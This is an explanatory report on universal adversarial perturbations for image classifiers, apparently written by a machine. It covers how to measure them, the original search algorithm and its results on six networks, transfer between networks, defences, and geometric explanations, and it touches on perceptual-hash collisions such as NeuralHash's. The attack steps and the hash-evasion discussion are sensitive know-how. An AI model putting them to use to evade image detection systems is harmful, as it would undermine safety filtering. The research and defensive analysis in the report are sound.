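# Universal adversarial perturbations: can one added pattern push many different images to the same model output?

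## What does it mean for one pattern to push many images to one output?

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single small pattern of pixel changes that alters an image-recognition model's output when added to almost any photograph. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that such patterns exist for the leading image classifiers of the time and can be faint enough for a viewer to miss. Researchers have since looked for them in other systems, including models that process images and text together.

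A pattern can change a model's output on most images without pushing those images to the same output. Whether one pattern can do both is a question for classifiers, which choose from a list of labels such as "teapot" or "goldfish", and a harder question for perceptual hashes, the short codes that online platforms use to recognise copies of known images.

### Images as points, labels as regions

A computer stores a colour photograph as a list of numbers. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common input size for image classifiers, has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255 for each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers in total. Such a list is called a vector and can be treated as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions, where two pictures that differ slightly in every pixel are close together. Adding a pattern to a picture adds the two lists number by number, which moves the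 point one step in a certain direction.

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to each point in this space. Most of the experiments on universal perturbations use networks that choose among the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All the points with the same label make up that label's decision region, and the surface where two regions meet is a decision boundary. Even a very short step changes the label if it crosses a boundary.

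An ordinary adversarial perturbation exploits this for one image. If k(x) is the label that the classifier gives to image x, the attacker looks for a small vector r such that k(x + r) differs from k(x). The shortest such r meets the nearest stretch of boundary at a right angle. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) sorts the methods into two groups. Some search for the smallest change that produces an error, while others fix the size in advance and search for the change most likely to succeed. Either way, the attacker has to compute a new perturbation for each image. A step that takes a photograph of a beagle over its nearest boundary may leave a photograph of a bus well inside its own region.

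A universal perturbation has to work without being tailored to each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define it as a single vector v, no larger than some limit, for which the classifier's label k(x + v) differs from k(x) on at least a chosen share of all natural images. Once the attacker has v, attacking a new photograph only requires adding v to it. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, treat universality as one more constraint on an ordinary perturbation, which is that it may not depend on the input. No natural cutoff separates a universal pattern from a non-universal one, as they also point out, so the term conveys little without the percentage of images the pattern works on.

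### The perturbation budget

The limit on size is the perturbation budget. Researchers measure size in two common ways.

The largest pixel change (the ℓ∞ norm) is the most the pattern raises or lowers any single value. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues limited it to 10 out of 255. The Euclidean length (the ℓ2 norm) is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, which they limited to 2,000. They report that the average image in their test set has a largest value of about 250 and a Euclidean length of about 50,000, so each limit is roughly 4% of the image's own size (own arithmetic).

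Many papers rescale pixel values from 0 to 1 and write the first budget as 10/255, which the survey calls a popular choice. *LAMP* (2026), an attack on models that answer questions about several images at once, uses 12/255.

The two budgets permit different patterns. Suppose the picture has 150,528 values, as above. A pattern with a Euclidean length of 2,000, spread evenly, changes each value by about 5. A pattern that changes every value by the full 10 has a length of nearly 3,900, which exceeds the Euclidean limit. The Euclidean limit would also allow a pattern that changes 64 values by 250 each, which the largest-change limit forbids (own arithmetic). Success rates at "budget 10" and "budget 2,000" are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same network.

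### Fooling, targeted and collapse rates

People often run together three claims about what a universal perturbation achieves, and each has its own measure:

- The fooling rate is the share of images whose label changes when the attacker adds the pattern, whatever it changes to: the share for which k(x + v) ≠ k(x).
- The targeted rate is the share of images that end up at one label t that the attacker chose beforehand: the share for which k(x + v) = t.
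- The collapse rate is the share of images that land on the single most common label after the addition, whether or not anybody chose that label.

An invented example with ten pictures shows how far these can come apart.

| Label before | After pattern A | After pattern B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| beagle | fox | parrot |
| teapot | vase | parrot |
| school bus | ambulance | parrot |
| goldfish | coral reef | parrot |
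| violin | banjo | parrot |
| mushroom | vase | parrot |
| canoe | paddle | parrot |
| tabby cat | lynx | parrot |
| lighthouse | obelisk | parrot |
| strawberry | strawberry | strawberry |

Patterns A and B each change nine labels out of ten, so both have a fooling rate of 90%, and that rate alone is not enough to distinguish them. Pattern A's most common result is "vase", with two pictures, so its collapse rate is 20%. Pattern B changes all nine labels to "parrot", so its collapse rate is 90%.

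The targeted rate of pattern B depends on which label the attacker wanted. It is 90% if the target was "parrot" and zero if the target was "wall clock", even though the pattern pushes nearly all the images to one label in both cases. The collapse rate can never be lower than the targeted rate, because it counts the images that received the most common label, whatever that label is.

The collapse rate can, however, exceed the fooling rate. If pattern B had sent the first nine pictures to "strawberry", all ten would share a label, but only nine would have changed, because the tenth was already labeled "strawberry". Since some pictures may already share a label, a collapse rate needs a baseline. In the table, every picture starts with its own label, so the most common label covers 10% before the pattern is added. In a folder that is already 60% beagles, a collapse rate of 60% might mean that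 the pattern had no effect.

Published patterns appear to partly resemble B. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that theirs sent many images to a few "dominant labels", although they had not chosen those labels as targets. Park and colleagues remark that untargeted patterns generally push most images towards one common label. But the main figure reported in this literature is usually the fooling rate, which counts changed labels whether or not they change to the same one. Papers also use the same term differently. Park and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the share of images that reach the target, while *LAMP* uses it for the share of altered inputs that produce any incorrect answer. A changed label can also be correct. If a classifier mistakes a fox for a beagle and the pattern changes the label to "fox", that still counts as a success in the fooling rate.

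### Seen and unseen images

An attacker finds a universal perturbation by searching on a finite batch of images. The usual method now adjusts the pattern in small steps to raise the classifier's average error on the batch, and trims the pattern whenever it exceeds the budget. Images in the batch are called seen images, and all others are called unseen.

Success on the images used in the search is weak evidence that a pattern works on images in general, because the search can adjust about 150,000 values to fit those images. A search on one image produces an ordinary adversarial perturbation, fitted to that image. A search on ten may find a pattern that happens to push those ten across their decision boundaries but has little effect on others. The attacker therefore has to test the pattern on photographs that were not used in the search.

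With enough seen images, a pattern can work almost as well on unseen ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a pattern for the network GoogLeNet from 10,000 images. It fooled the network on 80.8% of those images and on 78.9% of 50,000 unseen ones. A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per ImageNet category, still fooled the network on more than 30% of the unseen images.

Better search methods have since closed much of that gap. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023) reports that patterns made from 500 images fooled three older networks on about 90% of unseen images, close to its result with 10,000. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) found that the size of the batch, even down to 100 images, made little difference on another network, ResNet-50,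 both for patterns without a target and for patterns aimed at the label "grey owl". *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reaches an average fooling rate of about 96% on unseen images across five older networks, using the full 10,000. These results are mostly fooling rates, which measure how often a pattern changes the output on new images but not how many of those images get the same output.

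Which of the two tests matters depends on the attacker's aim. A pattern meant for a fixed set of a thousand photographs only has to work on those photographs, but one meant for new pictures has to work on images that weren't used to create it.

### From labels to hash codes

A perceptual hash is a short code that a program computes from an image, so that images that look alike get the same or similar codes and images that look different get different ones. By contrast, changing one pixel scrambles the whole of a cryptographic hash, the usual fingerprint for computer files. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) gives a simplified example in which the program turns the picture grey, lays a five-by-five grid over it, and writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one, producing a code of 25 binary digits, or bits. The Hamming distance between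 two codes of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ, so 01000 and 01010 are at distance 1. Many systems accept a near-match. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), for example, treats two pictures as duplicates when their 64-bit codes differ in at most 2 positions. Two pictures that look different but receive the same code form a hash collision.

The best-known hash in this debate is NeuralHash, a 96-bit code that Apple announced in 2021 as part of a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) states that NeuralHash is meant to give visually similar images the same hash and different images different hashes.

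The fooling, targeted and collapse rates all carry over to hashes, with "code" in place of "label", but the fooling rate becomes much less informative and the collapse rate is the one to look at. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, saved 250,000 photographs again at low JPEG quality, and NeuralHash returned exactly the same code for only 49% of them. Routine compression therefore counts as "fooling" the hash about half the time. Yet the codes changed by less than one bit in 96 on average (own arithmetic from their mean distance), so a system that accepts near-matches would hardly be affected.

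Pushing many images to one code is a much stricter condition than pushing them to one label. A choice among 1,000 labels carries about 10 bits of information, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A 96-bit code has 2⁹⁶ possible values, about 8 × 10²⁸. If images were spread evenly over the labels and over the codes, two random images would share a label once in 1,000 pairs and a code once in 8 × 10²⁸ pairs. Accepting near-matches of up to 2 bits raises the number of acceptable codes from one to 4,657, which is still a negligible share of the possible values (own arithmetic).

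A classifier and a hash also produce their outputs differently. A classifier returns the label with the highest score, so a pattern can succeed by raising one score above the other 999. For pictures to share a hash, all 96 bits must match in every picture. A pattern that set each bit to the desired value in 99% of pictures, independently of the other bits, would get the entire code right in only 38% of them (own arithmetic).

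Counting codes in this way assumes that images use them evenly, which is roughly but not exactly true. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025), which proposes a different 96-bit hash, models the bits of unrelated images as independent coin flips. McKeown and Buchanan compared each of about a million photographs with 50 others chosen at random and found that NeuralHash codes differed in 49.7% of their bits on average, close to the 50% expected from coin flips. But the standard deviation was 6.0 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for 96 independent fair coins (own arithmetic), so some pairs of codes are closer together, and some farther apart, than they would be by chance alone.

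Some groups of images depart further from the ideal. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image collection, shows unrelated pictures whose 64-bit codes differ by one bit because their layouts and colours are similar. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* reports several NeuralHash collisions between different-looking pictures of human faces. For sets like these, 2⁹⁶ overstates how far apart the codes are initially.

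Adding the same content to every image can also make their codes more similar. McKeown and Buchanan put the same black border, 30 pixels wide, around every photograph, though this is far too visible to count as a small perturbation. Under Blockhash, which builds a 256-bit code from the average colour of blocks of the image, the mean distance between unrelated photographs fell from about 126 bits to about 84. Under NeuralHash, which produces a 96-bit code, it stayed at about 48 bits.

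## What did the first experiments on image classifiers find?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported the first experiments on universal perturbations in a paper they released in 2016 and presented in 2017 at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference. Their main finding was that one faint pattern changed the label of roughly eight or nine photographs in ten on every network they tried. The paper gives much less information about how many of those photographs ended up with the same label.

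Written as formulas, the team's definition of a universal perturbation sets two conditions on the pattern v:

1. Its size stays within the budget: ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ, where ξ is the limit and p says which measure of size applies.
2. It changes enough labels: P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ, where x is a natural image drawn at random, P is the probability, and δ is the share of failures the attacker will tolerate.

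With δ = 0.2, for instance, the pattern must change the label of at least 80% of images. Neither condition requires a particular new label.

### The algorithm

The search begins with an empty pattern, v = 0, and goes through the seen images one at a time.

1. Add the current pattern to the next image. If the label already differs from the original, go on to another image.
2. If it does not, find the shortest extra push that takes the altered image over its nearest decision boundary, which is the smallest r for which k(x + v + r) ≠ k(x).
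3. Add that push to the pattern.
4. If the pattern now exceeds the budget, replace it with the closest pattern that does not. Under a per-pixel budget of 10, this means cutting every value above 10 down to 10 and raising every value below −10 to −10.
5. After a full pass, measure the fooling rate on the seen images. Stop if it exceeds 1 − δ, and otherwise make another pass.

Step 2 requires finding the shortest push, but no formula gives it exactly for a deep network. The team approximated it with DeepFool, a method that three of the four authors had published earlier.

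An invented example shows how the steps interact. Suppose each picture has only two pixels, and the added pattern can change each pixel by at most 3.5. Picture A has the values (10, 20) and changes label once its first value reaches 13. Picture B has the values (30, 10) and changes label once they add up to 45. Picture C has the values (20, 40) and changes label once its second value reaches 42.

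| Picture | Shortest extra push | Pattern before trimming | Pattern after trimming | Pictures with a new label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | A |
| B | (1, 1) | (4, 1) | (3.5, 1) | A |
| C | (0, 1) | (3.5, 2) | (3.5, 2) | A, B, C |

In the second row, the push for B takes it exactly to its boundary, but the pattern then exceeds its size limit, and trimming the pattern leaves B half a unit short. The push for C happens to make up the difference. B's values are now (33.5, 12), which add up to 45.5, and the search can stop after one pass.

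No single picture's shortest push would have done this alone. A's push, (3, 0), changes only A, and C's push, (0, 2), changes only C. B's push, measured from the original picture, is (2.5, 2.5), which also changes C but leaves A at 12.5.

The example works because the three pushes point in compatible directions. If a fourth picture changed label only when its first value fell by 3, no pattern could change the labels of both that picture and A, and the search would never reach a fooling rate of 100%. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* that the original algorithm is not guaranteed to converge. We can therefore learn something about the networks from its success on thousands of photographs at once, as the next section discusses.

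The order of the images also affects the pattern. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the seen images five times and computed a pattern for GoogLeNet each time, they got five different patterns. The normalised inner product of any two, which is 1 for patterns that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was at most 0.1. A network therefore has many universal patterns, and the algorithm stops at the first one that is good enough.

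### Results on six networks

The team tested six networks trained on ImageNet: CaffeNet, VGG-F, VGG-16, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. All are convolutional networks, which pass small filters over a picture in many successive layers. For each network, the team computed one pattern under each of the two budgets, 10 out of 255 per pixel and a Euclidean length of 2,000. They computed each pattern from 10,000 training photographs, about ten per label, and tested it on the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. The fooling rates were as follows.

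| Network | Budget 10 per pixel, seen | Budget 10 per pixel, unseen | Length 2,000, seen | Length 2,000, unseen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% | 85.9% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% | 90.7% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 86.9% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% | 82.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% | 89.7% | 88.5% |

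Results on seen and unseen images differ by at most 2.4 percentage points in the table (own arithmetic), so the patterns' success did not depend on the particular photographs used in the search. Noise alone does not explain it either, since a random pattern of length 2,000 changed only about 10% of CaffeNet's labels.

VGG-16 has nearly the lowest rate under the first budget and the highest under the second, so the table does not reliably rank the networks by weakness. Later methods have pushed VGG-16's rate above 98% under the first budget, which shows that the search, not the network, limited the original rate to 78%.

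The team also varied the number of seen images for GoogLeNet, from 500 to 4,000. With 500 images, the perturbation fooled the network on over 30% of unseen photographs. This result has held up less well than the others. When Zhang and colleagues reran the original algorithm with 500 images for their 2025 paper, it fooled GoogLeNet on 15.9% of unseen photographs.

### Moving a pattern to another network

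An attacker may not have access to the network they want to fool, so the team tested each network's pattern, unaltered, on the other five. In the table below, each row is the network the team computed the pattern for, and each column is the network they tested it on. The budget is 10 per pixel throughout.

| Pattern from | CaffeNet | VGG-F | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
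| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 74.0% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 47.7% | 48.0% |
| VGG-F | 71.8% | 93.7% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 48.4% | 47.4% |
| VGG-16 | 55.8% | 63.4% | 78.3% | 73.1% | 56.5% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 57.2% | 64.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 43.8% | 46.2% | 39.2% | 39.8% | 78.9% | 45.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3% | 46.3% | 47.0% | 45.5% | 50.5% | 84.0% |

When a perturbation computed for one network is tested on a different one, the fooling rates run from 39.2% to 74.0% and average 52% (own arithmetic). The four highest rates all come from two pairs of networks (CaffeNet with VGG-F, and VGG-16 with VGG-19). Without those four, the average is 49%.

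Transfer between two networks can also be uneven. The VGG-16 pattern changes 63.4% of ResNet-152's labels, while the ResNet-152 pattern changes 47.0% of VGG-16's. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues highlight the VGG-19 pattern, which fools every other tested network on more than 53% of images. They call such patterns "doubly universal" because they work across both images and networks.

"Universal adversarial perturbations" qualifies its claim that the patterns transfer between networks with "to some extent". The qualification is fair, because for most pairs of networks, about half the photographs keep their label when a pattern made for one network is applied to the other. Fooling rates measure only how often labels change, so they do not show whether a pattern that favours certain labels on one network favours the same ones on another.

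### Dominant labels

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with a node for each label and an arrow from label i to label j if the pattern made the model classify most images of class i as j. The graph split into separate groups, and within each group most arrows led to one label, called the dominant label. Their conference poster shows one group of sixteen mostly household labels, including pillow, tray, refrigerator, television and wardrobe. Another group, shown in the paper, includes great grey owl, platypus, Arctic fox and leopard, but also digital clock.

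This is evidence of collapse, since nobody chose those labels. But the graph is a poor guide to the collapse rate, because several dominant labels divide the images among them and each arrow records only a majority. The validation set has about 50 photographs per class, so an arrow can mean that all 50 went to the dominant label or that only 26 did.

Suppose the thousand classes split into two equal groups, each with one dominant label. If every arrow stood for 26 images out of 50 and the rest were scattered across other labels, the more common of the two dominant labels would receive about 26% of all images. If instead one label took every image in its own group and 24 out of every 50 in the other, the most the graph allows, it would receive about 74%. The same graph fits both cases. These percentages are this report's own arithmetic, and the groups are invented.

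Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show twelve photographs with the labels that GoogLeNet gave them after the pattern was added. Eight were picked at random from the validation set and four come from a mobile phone. Indian elephant, African grey and macaw appear twice each, and six other labels appear once. The most common label covers 2 pictures in 12, or 17% (own arithmetic), which is much closer to pattern A in the previous section's table than to pattern B. The paper's opening figure looks more like collapse. It shows nine pictures, including a joystick, a balloon and a flagpole, and eight of them are labelled as dogs after the pattern is added. However, those eight labels cover five breeds, and only three are Labradors. Neither set is large enough to estimate a rate.

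The team hypothesizes that these labels dominate because they fill large regions of image space, so a pattern that moves images in some common direction is likely to land many of them there. The paper presents this idea as a guess and doesn't measure the regions. The graph would look much the same if the dominant labels had regions of ordinary size that happened to lie in the direction of this particular pattern. Graphs for several patterns on the same network would help decide between these explanations, because a label with an unusually large region should dominate under most patterns, whatever their direction.

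### Stronger patterns on the same networks

Most later methods replace the one-image-at-a-time search with the small batch-by-batch steps described in the previous section. This approach became common after Shafahi and colleagues used it. Each step raises the network's average loss, a number that grows as its answers get worse. The loss on a single image has no upper limit, so a pattern could in principle produce a high average loss by making the network very wrong about one image. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap the loss per image.

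They ran the original algorithm and their own on the same 5,000 photographs for ten passes, with a budget of 10 per pixel. They measured accuracy, the share of correct labels, rather than the fooling rate. On unseen images, the original method cut VGG-16's accuracy from 70.9% to 36.0%, and theirs cut it to 22.5%. For an early version of Google's Inception network, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 40.7% with the original method and to 19.8% with theirs. Their method was about 13 times faster on average.

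Fooling rates at the original budget have kept rising since. Zhang and colleagues' 2025 paper lists the published averages over five older networks: 82.5% for the original algorithm, 87.1% for a 2018 method that trains a second network to produce patterns, and 92.9% for a 2020 method that updates the pattern directly. Their own method, which averages about 96%, deliberately makes the search harder. Before each update, it slightly adjusts both the network's weights and the seen images to make the network more confident in the original labels, then looks for a pattern that still fools it.

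| Network | Original method, as published | Original method, rerun in 2025 | 2025 method | 2025 method, 500 seen images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 93.3% | 84.3% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 55.0% | 93.3% | 88.1% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 75.4% | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 74.8% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 57.4% | 92.9% | 83.9% |

These are fooling rates on images that were not used to compute the pattern, with each pixel value changed by at most 10. Except in the last column, each pattern was computed from 10,000 images. The published AlexNet figure is actually for CaffeNet, a close variant.

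The rerun in the second column is a reason for some caution about the published results in the first. It averages 69%, about 13 points lower (own arithmetic), and the difference for ResNet-152 is nearly 27 points. The stopping rule is a likely cause, since the original algorithm continues until it reaches a chosen fooling rate, and a rerun with a fixed number of passes may stop sooner. The existence of the patterns is not in doubt, because later methods score much higher.

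Transfer between networks has also improved, though less. The average fooling rate on networks other than the one a pattern was made for rose from 51% in the original table to 64% with the 2025 method. These averages are my own arithmetic and cover the same five networks, counting CaffeNet as AlexNet.

Attackers can now also make these patterns without any training data. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) describes one, again at 10/255, that fools VGG-16 on 96.3% of images. Its average fooling rate is 75.7% across five networks, four of which were not used to make it.

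### Newer architectures

The networks discussed so far all date from 2015 or earlier. Many current image models are vision transformers, which divide a picture into square patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. Universal patterns also affect these models, but comparable figures are harder to find.

Zhang and colleagues computed patterns on four vision transformers and tested them on the five older convolutional networks. With changes of up to 10 per pixel, the average fooling rate was between 39.5% and 54.6%, depending on which transformer was used to compute the pattern. The original paper found similar rates for patterns transferred between unrelated convolutional networks.

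Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026) tested the other direction in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*. They evolved a pattern on GoogLeNet with a genetic algorithm, which mixes and mutates candidate patterns and keeps the better ones, and then added it to images for two other networks. Accuracy fell from 69.8% to 40.6% on GoogLeNet, from 76.1% to 30.9% on ResNet-50, and from 81.1% to 58.2% on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Every correct answer lost is a changed label, so the fooling rate is at least as large as the drop in accuracy. The pattern therefore changed at least 45.2% of ResNet-50's labels and at least 22.9% of the transformer's.

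Wang and colleagues limit the mean squared change per pixel value, rather than the usual maximum change of 10, and report an average below 50 on the scale from 0 to 255. A pattern that changed every value by 10 would have a mean squared change of 100, so theirs is weaker by that measure. But their pattern may change single pixels by more than 10, and for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a mean squared change of 50 corresponds to a Euclidean length of about 2,740, well above the original limit of 2,000 (own arithmetic). The 22.9% suggests that the transformer is vulnerable to a pattern made for a very different network, but it does not measure how vulnerable the transformer would be to a pattern made for it.

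Adversarial patterns seem to transfer well between transformers in at least one specialised field. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) presents a single pattern that transfers between several large models for medical tissue images. The method pushes each image's embedding, the list of numbers the network uses to represent the image, away from its original direction, rather than trying to change a label.

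How a network was trained also affects how well it withstands universal perturbations. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compares a network trained on labelled pictures with seven that first learned from unlabelled pictures. Under one universal attack, the network trained on labelled pictures kept an accuracy of 26.7% on ImageNet, while the other seven ranged from 7.8% to 51.1%. These accuracies can be compared with each other, but not with the fooling rates above.

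### Training a network to resist

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried the obvious defence, showing the network some patterns during training, on VGG-F. They computed ten universal patterns, added one of them at random to about half of the training images, and trained the network for five more passes. For each image, they scaled the pattern to the smallest strength that changed the label, which they found less prone to overfitting. They then tested the retrained network with a new pattern computed against it, as an attacker would.

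Retraining lowered the fooling rate from 93.7% to 76.2%. Repeating the whole procedure with ten fresh patterns gave 80.0%, and a third round gave 79%, so the later rounds brought no further improvement.

Zhang and colleagues find this unsurprising in their 2021 survey. A network trained on a fixed set of patterns should learn to ignore them, but there is no particular reason to expect it to resist others. The five nearly perpendicular patterns for GoogLeNet suggest that there can be many others.

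The natural remedy is to keep recomputing the pattern as the network changes, but this took too much computation with the original algorithm. Shafahi and colleagues made it practical with universal adversarial training, which keeps a single pattern throughout. For each batch of images, the method first adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, then adjusts the pattern to increase that loss. This takes only twice as much computation as ordinary training.

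When a universal attack could change each pixel by at most 10, an ordinarily trained AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.4% on clean photographs to 3.9%. Universal adversarial training raised its accuracy under attack to 42.0% but lowered its accuracy on clean photographs to 49.5%. The same training raised a ResNet-101's accuracy under attack from 7.2% to 74.4%. A variant that updates the weights and the pattern in the same step adds almost no computation, but it left AlexNet with only 28.3% under attack. The 2017 defence therefore failed more because its patterns were fixed than because of any basic inability of these networks to resist.

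Ordinary adversarial training, which uses a fresh perturbation for every image, can also make a network resist universal patterns. A network that withstands every perturbation of a given size must also withstand a universal one of that size. Shafahi and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with each pixel value changed by at most 8. A network trained this way scored 87.3% on clean images and 86.1% under a universal attack, while an ordinary network dropped from 95.2% to 9.2%. Their own method scored 93.5% and 91.8%. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) likewise found per-image training "surprisingly effective" against universal patterns, but it reduced clean accuracy more than training designed for them.

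The argument holds only for perturbations no larger than those used in training. Shafahi and colleagues knew of no ImageNet network that could withstand per-image perturbations of 10 per pixel, the usual limit for universal ones. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), which attacks networks without access to their weights, finds that its patterns work less well against robustly trained CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models. It also finds that these models still take a lot of computation to train and are less accurate on clean images.

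Repairing a trained network takes less computation. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, found that a universal pattern makes activity in the later layers depend on a small number of features. They generate images with this property, without computing any universal pattern, and briefly train the network to label them correctly, using at most 5% of the original training data. Against patterns aimed at a chosen label, accuracy rose from 13.4% to 61.7% for ResNet-50 and from 6.7% to 43.1% for VGG-19. The repair took 8 minutes for ResNet-50 and lowered its accuracy on clean images by two points. For VGG-19, it took 36 minutes and lowered clean accuracy by four points.

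Cleaning the image before classification gives mixed results. In the 2025 tests by Zhang and colleagues, their pattern still had an average fooling rate of 80.1% after JPEG compression. A network trained to remove perturbations reduced the rate to 50.9%, and DiffPure, which adds random noise to the image and then removes it with an image-generating model, reduced it to 39.7%. But two weaker attacks scored almost as high under DiffPure, both at 37.8%, so the cleaning itself, rather than the pattern, may have changed many of those labels.

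## Why do different images share a weakness to the same pattern?

Explanations of universal perturbations fall into two groups, which the 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues calls the geometric and the feature perspective. In the geometric accounts, the decision boundaries near different images have similar orientations or shapes, so one step can cross many of them. In the feature accounts, the pattern contains something that the network treats as evidence for a particular class, regardless of the image it is added to. A step that crosses many boundaries changes many labels, but the new labels may differ from image to image, whereas evidence for one class should push many images towards that class.

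### Boundaries that face the same way

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first compared the shortest perturbation that changes an image's label, of length r, with a random perturbation that does the same. In a space of d dimensions, the random one must be about √d × r long, because only about 1/√d of its length points in any one direction. The team estimates this length at roughly 20,000 for most ImageNet photographs. With 150,528 dimensions, √d is 388, so r is about 52 (own arithmetic). That is close to the average of 64 that Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) measured on AlexNet in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*.

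The boundaries near different photographs must have something in common, because the team's patterns worked on most new photographs at a length of 2,000. If the boundaries faced in unrelated directions, a pattern computed from some photographs would work no better on new ones than a random step, which needs a length of about 20,000.

This argument only works for unseen images. Suppose n seen images have flat boundaries, and their shortest perturbations all have length r and are perpendicular to one another. The sum of these perturbations reaches all n boundaries and has length √n × r. With r at 52, a pattern of length 2,000 could therefore change the labels of about 1,500 seen images that have nothing in common, while having almost no effect on new ones (own arithmetic).

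To see what the boundaries share, the team computed the shortest perturbation for many validation images on CaffeNet, scaled each to length 1, and used them as the columns of a matrix. Each column is a normal, meaning it is perpendicular to the boundary near its image. The matrix's singular values measure how strongly the normals line up along a series of perpendicular directions. For a linear classifier with two labels, all the normals lie on one line, so only one singular value is above zero. The values decline slowly for randomly chosen normals, but CaffeNet's fell quickly, which suggests that most of its normals lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space.

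To test this, the team drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the 100 strongest directions. It fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of a separate set of images, compared with 10% for random vectors from the whole space. A random vector of that length has a typical component of 200 along any given direction inside the subspace if drawn from the subspace, but only about 5 if drawn from the whole space (own arithmetic), so an improvement is expected. The search algorithm reaches about 85% because it looks for the best direction instead of taking a random one.

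Flat boundaries, however, would limit how many images a random vector could affect. It would point away from the nearest boundary for about half of them, and lengthening it would not help with those. The 38% is compatible with this limit, but results well above 50% would need another explanation.

### Direction and starting point

An older explanation of adversarial examples suggested that a perturbation's direction should matter more than the image it is added to. In Jetley and colleagues' summary, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed that networks are vulnerable because they have very many inputs and respond to them too linearly. In a fully linear classifier, each label's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so adding a given pattern changes that label's score by the same amount in every image.

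An invented example with two photographs and three labels shows the consequence.

| | Beagle | School bus | Parrot | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph 1 | 9 | 2 | 4 | beagle |
| Photograph 2 | 1 | 8 | 3 | school bus |
| Change from the pattern | −1 | 0 | +6 | |
| Photograph 1 with the pattern | 8 | 2 | 10 | parrot |
| Photograph 2 with the pattern | 0 | 8 | 9 | parrot |

The model labels both photographs "parrot" because the pattern raises that score more than any other. If the pattern were scaled up enough, the model would label every image "parrot". In a fully linear model, we should therefore expect one pattern both to change the outputs for many images and to make those outputs the same.

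Deep networks are at best locally linear. Near any one image, a model's scores change roughly as a weighted sum of the changes to the pixels, but the weights can differ from image to image, so a direction that works on one photograph may do nothing to another. This is presumably why the 2021 survey finds that local linearity explains perturbations made for single images but does not extend easily to universal ones. Zhang, Benz and colleagues also object, in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020), that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust.

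### Boundaries that curve

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), later retitled *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations: a geometric perspective*, proves a result for flat boundaries. Suppose that every image is the same distance r from its nearest boundary and that all the normals lie in a subspace of m dimensions. Then some pattern v, no longer than √(e × m)/δ times r, works on at least a share 1 − δ of images, where e is about 2.718. Here, v "works" on an image in the weak sense that either adding or subtracting it changes the label.

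For a linear classifier with 1,000 labels, m is 999. With δ = 0.2, the guaranteed length is about 260 times r, or roughly 13,500 if r is 52 (own arithmetic). The team reports that for deep networks, m is typically larger than the number of labels. This upper limit allows for shorter patterns, but it leaves largely unexplained why patterns of length 2,000 succeed.

One proposed explanation is the curvature of the model's decision boundaries. A boundary is positively curved if it bends around the region that contains the image. If a point 1 unit inside a circle of radius 50 moves parallel to the nearest part of the edge, it leaves the circle after about 10 units in either direction (own arithmetic). If the edge were straight, the point could move parallel to it forever without crossing. When the boundaries near many images curve this way along the same direction, moving the images in that direction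 can change all their labels, even if the boundaries' normals are unrelated.

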